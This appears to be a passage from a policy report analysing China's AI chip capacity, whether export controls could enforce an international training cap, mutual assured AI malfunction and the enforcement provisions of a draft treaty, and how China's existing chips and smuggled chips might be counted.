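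China is furthest behind in lithography. In July a Shanghai company delivered the first five Chinese-made immersion DUV machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). They are part of a programme for making 28-nanometre chips, which are several generations older than the chips SMIC makes for Huawei. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's target of five machines a year with ASML's 130. If a servicing ban disabled 2% of the working imported machines each month, China would lose about 65 out of 300 in the first year.

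Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are further off. In October a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which it said was 90% domestic, but commercial machines need several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production, so late 2029 at the earliest, and a factory would still need the rest of the machine. James reports that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but has made no chips.

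### Why the estimates of total output differ

Analysts agree that Huawei produces at most a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but they count different things. The table gives their figures for 2026 in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's ratings for Huawei's chips and counting a B300 as 2.5 H100s.

| Estimate | Huawei's output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | Nvidia | Just under 4% |
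| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | Nvidia | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | Nvidia | About 4% |
| IFP | 155,000–400,000 | All US production | 1–2% |

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire started from public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, assumed rapid growth, and doubled the result for the high case. Epoch AI started from the memory that Huawei could obtain, including foreign memory. Feith (2026) cited IFP's figures in Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*. IFP divides by total US production, which includes more than Nvidia's chips. Google's chips alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

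The US Commerce Department's estimate was far lower. In June 2025 it said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone. Foreign parts may explain some of the difference. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made almost 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and an estimate of what Chinese factories can produce would leave those out. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators that American companies probably make a hundred times as many AI chips as China. That is hard to reconcile with even the Commerce figure, which implies a ratio of about 22 to one for Nvidia. Chhabra was speaking for Anthropic, which wants tighter controls.

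The estimates in the table all exclude Cambricon and the other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Reports of China's growing self-sufficiency often use another measure, the share of the Chinese market that domestic chips supply. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to reach 90%. But Beijing could reach 90% just by keeping Nvidia out, which would leave Chinese developers with less compute than before. Since 2022, China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute, including the chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72%.

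### Enough chips to break a training cap

Suppose that China wanted to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month at 40% utilisation. It would need

10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds) ≈ 97,500 H100-equivalents

or roughly 100,000. Huawei's output for 2026 would be enough for nine such runs at once on Epoch AI's estimate, and for at least one on IFP's lowest. The chips with Chinese HBM would be just enough for one. All of these runs would be 100 times larger than the MIRI draft allows. In about ten hours, Huawei produces enough chips for a month-long run at the draft's cap.

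Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, but at 40% utilisation it could still reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. It could reach 10^27, a higher ceiling that Anthony Aguirre proposes, in about a year. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Epoch AI expects it to grow to 141,000 by early 2028.

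Export controls on chips therefore can't enforce a low training cap against China. Even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to China now, it would have enough chips for a training run far above the limit. Only inspectors or a decision by Beijing could prevent such a run. Huawei's chips may fall well short of 40% utilisation in training, but even at 20% the run would need less than a quarter of one year's production.

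### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers find it much easier to run finished models on domestic chips than to train new ones. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's V4 supported Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered them in bulk within weeks. A comment is weak evidence, but it fits DeepSeek's later plans. The Straits Times reported in September that the company intends to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek and its peers still train largely on Nvidia chips, according to the same article, so DeepSeek probably used them for most of V4's training.

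DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's and harder to work with. Software also affects how much of a chip's speed developers can use. On paper, the Ascend 910C is about 79% as fast as an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well.

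Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows training.

The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can already support training far above the MIRI cap. Fifty thousand chips as fast as the 910C would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours at 40% utilisation, or in about three days at 10%.

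Huawei's software will probably improve. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have good reason to find its faults and help fix them, much as American laboratories have done for Nvidia. Poor software matters a great deal to a company in a commercial race, but it would matter less to a government with a secret project, which could accept crashes and a few months' delay if nobody else was allowed to train anything comparable.

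### Whether export controls slowed China or sped it up

Critics of export controls argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Allen, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, accepts that they increased China's desire for self-sufficiency but doubts that they made China move faster. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, and China's leaders treated this as a turning point. The next year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace American equipment because it feared future controls, though no significant ones applied to it yet. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full time.

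As evidence that controls slowed China, Allen points to the years just before they took effect. Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, in 2019, before Nvidia had one. SMIC had ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine in April 2018. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC and persuaded the Dutch government to block delivery of the machine. SMIC has been stuck at roughly 7 nanometres for years, and Huawei's best chip is now slower than one Nvidia launched in 2022.

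China's dominance in solar cells and electric cars also weakens the critics' case, because it arose without American export controls to provoke it. Allen cites a Bernstein Research analysis that found technical difficulty predicted China's progress in each part of the chip industry better than the strictness of controls did. Feith, a former official who favours tighter controls, adds that relaxing them would help China's efforts rather than end them.

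On this evidence, the controls have slowed China's production of advanced AI chips so far, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. They have also directed China's effort towards what they don't block. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding tools, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. If that effort succeeds, the controls could leave China with a more independent industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have built, even though they have set it back by most of a decade. That possibility matters for planning a halt that lasts decades, though not for a short pause.

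### How long chip supply remains useful pressure

Withholding chips and memory may put the most pressure on China in 2027, when Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory will be gone and CXMT's replacement will still be scarce. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, but a faster processor doesn't solve a shortage of memory. Forecasts for the years after 2027 diverge.

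| Forecast | Expected progress | What it implies for pressure |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 | Grows until at least 2027 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, 1% of Nvidia's | Stays strong through 2028 |
| Epoch AI, rapid memory growth | 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | Weakens considerably by 2030 |
| Futurum | Chinese memory has a chance to catch up in 2028 | Withholding HBM may stop working in 2028 |
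| Forum comment | China may overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV | Could disappear in the early 2030s |

The Epoch AI forecasts deserve the most weight because they consider memory, yield and chip speed together. In the rapid-growth case, China's memory makers use 18 times as many wafers for HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce half to three-quarters as much computing power a year as Nvidia does now. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but China could supply a large AI industry of its own.

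Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a more optimistic account of Chinese memory, in which CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of a recent South Korean generation. Downing later reported that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, which contradicts this. The forum commenter, writing in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, also expects electricity shortages to slow the United States. The commenter's date is one person's guess, but it is compatible with Li's timetable for the EUV light source if everything else goes well.

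Access to foreign chipmaking tools will probably remain a useful source of pressure on China for longer than access to foreign chips. More memory would let China make more of its current processors, but SMIC would still need imported lithography machines to print them. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography until after 2030, and domestic production of five DUV machines a year could not replace the imported ones.

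Beijing does not act as if it feels this pressure. Chip controls were absent from the discussions at the Beijing summit in May, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to China feeling less urgency about getting relief from them. McGuire thinks that China was almost certainly bargaining for better chips when it turned away Nvidia's H20s. Both may be true, since China can wait for a better offer if it expects to make its own chips in a few years.

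How much China needs foreign chips also depends on whether the AI race continues. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Three more years of that growth after Grok 4 would lead to runs of about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. Finishing one in three months would take around 12 million H100-equivalents, 12 times what Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM. If China were still racing, it would badly want imports. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would need foreign chips only to run models, which Chinese chips already do fairly well. So once China had signed, access to foreign chips would matter less to it, and the threat of losing that access would do less to deter cheating.

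## Threats of sabotage and force

Since export controls can't enforce a low training cap against China, some planners would threaten forbidden AI projects directly. Some of them would use sabotage, and in the worst case military force, to enforce a treaty that China has signed. Others expect the fear of sabotage to restrain both China and the United States without a treaty.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

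The main proposal for restraint without a treaty is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, it might develop weapons that overcame everyone else's nuclear deterrent. If the rival lost control, the AI would threaten every country. Other governments would therefore have good reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

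States would escalate from spying on each other's AI projects to covertly interfering with them, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres if earlier warnings failed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want governments to discuss these steps with each other in advance. They also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

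*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, points out that each side must be able to see what the other is building and to sabotage or attack it. Sabotage and attack are currently easier than monitoring. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. For monitoring, the MIRI paper mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members flew over each other's territory to check on military activity. But China never joined that treaty, and aerial photographs of a data centre don't show whether the AI inside is serving customers or designing its successor.

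The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can strike back after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made that stand-off reliable, including an unmistakable trigger and near-certain retaliation. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by this list, because states would act before a project succeeds and wouldn't need to retaliate afterwards. They compare such action to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply answers some objections, since a government that expects sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. But an attacker still has to know when to act and be willing to do it.

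MAIM would also enforce a different limit from a training cap. It is meant mainly to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely without people. A country could train very large models without crossing that line, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that states under MAIM could still build an AI that escapes control. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

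### Recognising a forbidden project in time

Unlike a missile launch, AI progress is gradual, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own would clearly justify disruption. Since they wrote, that threshold has become harder to identify because AI already speeds up AI research, which is one reason Amodei came to favour slower progress. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge how much human researchers still contribute.

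Precise red lines may not be necessary. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has taken down the power grid to test where the threshold lies. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing.

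What outsiders can see may also mislead them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Washington could make the opposite mistake if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and took this for a race to superintelligence. Either government might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

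Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose that five of 100 large projects are forbidden, and that spies recognise 90% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the rest. On average they would flag 4.5 forbidden projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so if every flagged project were attacked, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects. If inspectors reduced the share of harmless projects wrongly suspected to 1%, more than 80% of the flagged projects would be forbidden. But MAIM in its minimal form requires no treaty and would have no inspectors.

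A rival may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that if those projections are wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line. This would leave more time, but crossing the earlier line would look less dangerous, so an attack would be harder to justify.

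### Whether the threat is believable

States have often sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But China, unlike those targets at the time, can reliably hit the American mainland with a nuclear weapon.

In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Since the United States held back when China had no nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders may doubt that it would attack now that China has around 600 warheads. A president might take a greater risk than Johnson did, but would have to be very sure that superintelligence would end American independence.

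Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could deter the attack by threatening to escalate. They report that the first Trump administration suggested in its 2018 nuclear review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

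That policy weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid. If vague American threats have kept rivals from attacking the grid, similar threats could keep China from attacking American data centres, and Chinese threats could protect Chinese ones. The example shows that ambiguity can deter attacks on infrastructure, but MAIM depends on governments being willing to carry out such attacks.

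The best reply is that governments can start small. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt foreign networks, so Hendrycks and Khoja don't think either needs much encouragement. They also expect views of what is acceptable to change, as happened when nuclear deterrence became normal. Covert sabotage is therefore a fairly believable threat, but it is also the kind that a determined government could most easily recover from. Physical attacks that might stop a project for years are much less believable.

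Even a believable threat might not be enough. In an earlier RAND critique, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. In the formula for when complying is the better choice, p > G / (G + L), sabotage mainly raises p, the chance that cheating fails. L, the loss from failure, may be little more than the value of the wrecked equipment. If G, the gain from successful cheating, is large, the saboteur therefore needs a very high chance of finding and stopping the project.

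Hendrycks and Khoja think threats would be useful even against a country that ignored them. The country would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would show other governments what it intended. That would slow its AI project, but those governments would still have to choose between accepting superintelligence and escalating further.

### Dispersal, hardening and secrecy

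A country that fears attack can spread its chips over several sites. Suppose that a saboteur has a 90% chance of disabling any one site, and that each site could finish the project alone. The chance of disabling all of them is 73% with three sites and 35% with ten. Smaller sites train more slowly, and chips in different places exchange data less easily. Under an international limit, though, a country running a secret project could accept some delay.

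If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a crisis could become more violent, because only the threat of missiles would be left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". Supporters of MAIM therefore want projects to stay vulnerable. This conflicts with ordinary security, because a laboratory that a foreign government can easily disrupt is also easier for criminals and spies to break into.

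Attacks and threats have led countries to hide weapons work before. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. In the 1960s, China moved much of its defence industry into the mountains because it feared war, and started digging an underground plutonium plant near Chongqing. It stopped work on the plant in 1984, after about 17 years, without producing any plutonium. Building a large industrial project in secret can therefore take longer than building it in the open. An underground AI data centre would also need a lot of power and cooling, so fear of attack would probably make a Chinese project more secret but not faster, at least for the first few years.

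Secrecy would still make the stand-off more dangerous. If each government expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first, as AI Frontiers explains. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps would reduce them. They are right about the race, but the critics' objection still applies to any country that would have kept its projects open without MAIM.

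Mazarr would remove the threat by having the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres and try to keep up in AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and say that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. Both proposals might make war less likely, but neither gives China a reason to limit its compute. Mazarr's proposal also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains a sudden advantage. If AI systems soon take over most AI research, that assumption will be much harder to defend.

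### What the threat assumes about Beijing

The United States leads in AI, so the first project to frighten a rival would probably be American. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece that shares its authors with *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts this. It predicts that rivals "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and it also calls on Washington to state its own threat clearly.

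Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, works through the case in which China does the threatening. For MAIM to slow American AI, three things have to be true:

1. China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney puts this at about 70%.
2. China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, which Delaney considers about 60% likely.
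3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war, also at about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but even if each were 80%, MAIM's chance of working would be only 51%.

Nothing in this chain directly limits China. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, because Washington would probably escalate if China kept racing. If Washington paused first, as Lifland proposes, a Chinese company might reach the frontier some months later, and the United States would then be the one making threats.

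China may be in a better position to make threats than the United States. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese spies will probably penetrate American companies more easily than American spies can penetrate Chinese ones, because China watches its laboratories more closely, though its open models reveal something about its progress. American AI also depends on chips from Taiwan, which is within range of Chinese missiles. If the United States encouraged MAIM to restrain China, the main effect could therefore be to make American companies more vulnerable.

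All this assumes that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to change the balance of power. Chinese officials don't seem to have commented publicly on MAIM. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden strategic defeat.

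A leadership with those views would have little reason to attack an American project. If Washington threatened to destroy a Chinese data centre to prevent superintelligence, Beijing would probably misread this as an attempt to cripple China's economy, much as its commerce ministry saw "technological hegemony" in Amodei's call for a slowdown. China might still back down if the threat was frightening enough, but it would have strong reason to resume work once it could protect itself.

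### Force that backs an agreement

The MIRI draft also relies on force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft by Scher and colleagues turns this into a legal procedure with "protective actions" as a last resort.

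| | MAIM without a treaty | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A project that a rival considers a threat to its survival | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that breaks the agreement |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | Any member, with a review by the Executive Council |
| First steps | Spying and covert sabotage | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies |
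| Explanation | At the attacker's discretion | A public statement of the targets, the purpose and the conditions for stopping |
| Limits on force | None that bind both sides | No conquest or regime change, and as little harm to civilians as practical |

Members would also promise not to retaliate against an action that followed these rules. For China, this could mean accepting an American strike on its territory. The draft justifies early action as self-defence under the UN Charter, an interpretation Beijing is unlikely to accept. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents, but China condemned both.

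The safeguards are weakest between the United States and China. China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, but the United States could still act on its own intelligence without a vote. If the Council then reviewed the action, the United States could veto a finding against it. China would have the same powers against the United States. In a serious dispute, the two could quickly end up in the situation that MAIM describes.

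But the agreement would make that situation less likely, because both governments would have accepted the same limit and inspectors would already be watching the declared clusters. The inspectors could clear up many false alarms before anyone considered force. The draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council approves a visit. In those six days, a cluster of 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times the training cap. The same cluster would need about six months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The procedure is therefore too slow to prevent a modest violation but would probably leave time to stop a much larger one.

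Scher and colleagues admit that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. They spell it out because they think clear consequences deter better and clear rules prevent abuse. That argument is reasonable for third countries, but leaving the use of force implicit might work better between Washington and Beijing. Each already knows that the other could act in self-defence, and a Chinese leader would find it much easier to sign a treaty that did not explicitly authorise bombing China.

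Force under the draft would be enforcement if the target country had accepted the rule and the rule also bound the attacker, but coercion if the target had never signed. The draft allows both, because protective actions can target non-members. If China stayed out, an American-led coalition could copy the draft's procedures, but it would be imposing a rule that China had rejected. The coalition would also lack the inspectors and declared sites that make false alarms less likely.

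MIRI thinks of the agreement as a defensive alliance against superintelligence. Britain and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, formed such an alliance against the greater danger of Nazi Germany. MIRI argues that deterrence alone can't work, because some governments or companies will believe they can control superintelligence and will race to build it despite the threats. The allies therefore have to make building it impossible. On this view, the United States and China would mostly work together to stop others, which is a far more believable use of force than attacking each other.

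The comparison has a weakness, which MIRI partly concedes. A hostile state is an external enemy, but each ally could itself try to build superintelligence, and might hope to control it and dominate the others. MIRI imagines that one of the two powers might be fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only had serious doubts about its safety. The less certain power would still be tempted to cheat, so the alliance would need inspections.

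One of MIRI's examples comes from the Chinese Communist Party's history. In 1937 the party formed a united front with its Nationalist enemies against Japan, after one of the Nationalists' generals kidnapped their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to make him stop fighting the Communists. By January 1941 Nationalist troops were attacking a Communist army again, although Japan still occupied much of the country. The shared danger brought the two sides together but didn't stop them from preparing to fight each other afterwards.

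## Counting the AI chips China already has

An alliance whose members might cheat would have to start by counting their AI chips, because inspectors can only monitor chips they know about. The United States and China would each want a baseline inventory of the other's chips. Outside estimates add up to about 3 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2026, but the true figure could easily be a million higher or lower.

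### The account, line by line

A baseline inventory of China's AI chips adds up legal imports, domestic output, smuggled chips, and chips and components not yet installed, then subtracts chips that have failed or been re-exported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) covers legal imports and domestic output in the most detail, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the newest estimate of smuggling.

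| Line | H100-equivalents | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports to the end of 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips to about the end of 2025 | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Chinese-made chips, 2026 | 1.1 million | Unknown | Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, scaled up to include other designers |
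| H200s delivered to the mainland, 2026 | Tens of thousands | Unknown | News reports |
| Failures, 2026 | −100,000 | Unknown | Assumes that 5% of chips fail each year |
| Total | About 3 million | | |

Most of the legal imports were H20s. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but Nvidia had slowed the H20 so much that they add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value, because the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 900,000 H100-equivalents in Chinese-made chips, and nine smaller designers account for the rest.

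The table leaves out chips in storage. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China, according to IFP, and was waiting for Beijing to approve imports. News reports in November put the stock in Hong Kong at 600,000, though Nvidia's accounts suggest far fewer. A treaty would have to specify whether chips in a Hong Kong warehouse count as chips in China.

A count of China's AI chips would also have to cover components, such as the almost 3 million Ascend dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count would have taken about 1.9 million dies if they all came from TSMC. The remaining million or so would be enough for 500,000 more 910Cs, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents, if Huawei had the memory for them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, but inspectors would want to check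 the warehouses to confirm that it was gone.

The failure figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published a failure rate for Chinese clusters. Smuggled chips may fail sooner because Nvidia won't service them. Owners could also easily cheat by listing working chips as dead, so inspectors should ask to see any chips reported dead. China probably re-exports few chips. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

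### Chips and H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China is much lower, at 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It comes from an Epoch AI dataset that leaves out smuggled chips and chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei. The units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million. Epoch AI's share for China, just over 5%, is also consistent with their figures.

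The distinction matters because inspectors have to find physical chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic output add up to about 4.4 million actual chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling adds almost 500,000. Inspectors would therefore be looking for nearly 5 million chips, not counting 2026 production.

Numerical precision can also cause confusion. An H100 is usually rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 8-bit speed to define an H100-equivalent. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) at the end of 2025. That would equal 1.6 million H100s if the officials meant 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they meant 8-bit. A useful declaration would list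 every chip by model and location, so that inspectors could do the conversion themselves.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings from smugglers offering restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. It also modeled smuggling from the likely number of sellers and the volume each one moves. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to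 1 million H100s.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, using chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and chips sold inside China. For the first, it added up 12 reported cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips. This produced a median estimate of 530,000. For sales inside China, Epoch AI used a model similar to CNAS's and got 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000.

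Two cases account for almost 90% of the supply-side evidence. In the larger one, the United States indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and others in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That would be about 141,000 H100-equivalents, but the indictment specifically alleges only that $510 million worth arrived. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the missing chips, roughly 50,000, went to China.

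American prosecutions in 2025 involved far fewer chips than the Super Micro case. Hao Global reached a plea deal over 1,776 H100s, while the cases against ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor concerned about 1,600 H100s and 400 older A100s. These total about 3,500 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of the alleged Super Micro total. One new case can therefore change the estimates considerably, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro news.

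Customs data provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers behind this gap are probably the same ones as in that case, but the gap supports an estimate in the hundreds of thousands without relying on the indictment.

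Searching for individual shipments finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named.

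### Why owners would hide smuggled chips

Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so their owners have more to fear from the American government than from the Chinese one. Declaring these chips could expose a company's suppliers to prosecution and put the company on an American blacklist. Feith cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two blacklisted universities with links to the Chinese military. The Chinese government might also prefer not to admit how much its AI companies depend on smuggled hardware.

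If declaring smuggled chips meant losing them, owners would do better to stay silent and hope inspectors didn't find them. An amnesty would give owners a reason to declare. Those who did so before a deadline could keep their chips in a monitored data centre without naming their suppliers, and the United States would promise not to punish them. Inspectors would confiscate any undeclared chips they found after the deadline.

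An amnesty would reward smugglers and deprive American prosecutors of evidence. It could also encourage more smuggling before the deadline, unless it covered only chips that had reached China before the negotiations began. But if the median estimate is right and every smuggled chip still works, a government that collected them all could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 22 days. Monitoring those chips is probably more important than punishing the people who sold them.

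The amnesty would have little effect on a government that wanted to hide chips of its own. But it would help inspectors, because once private owners had good reason to come forward, Beijing would find it harder to blame an undeclared cluster on smugglers.

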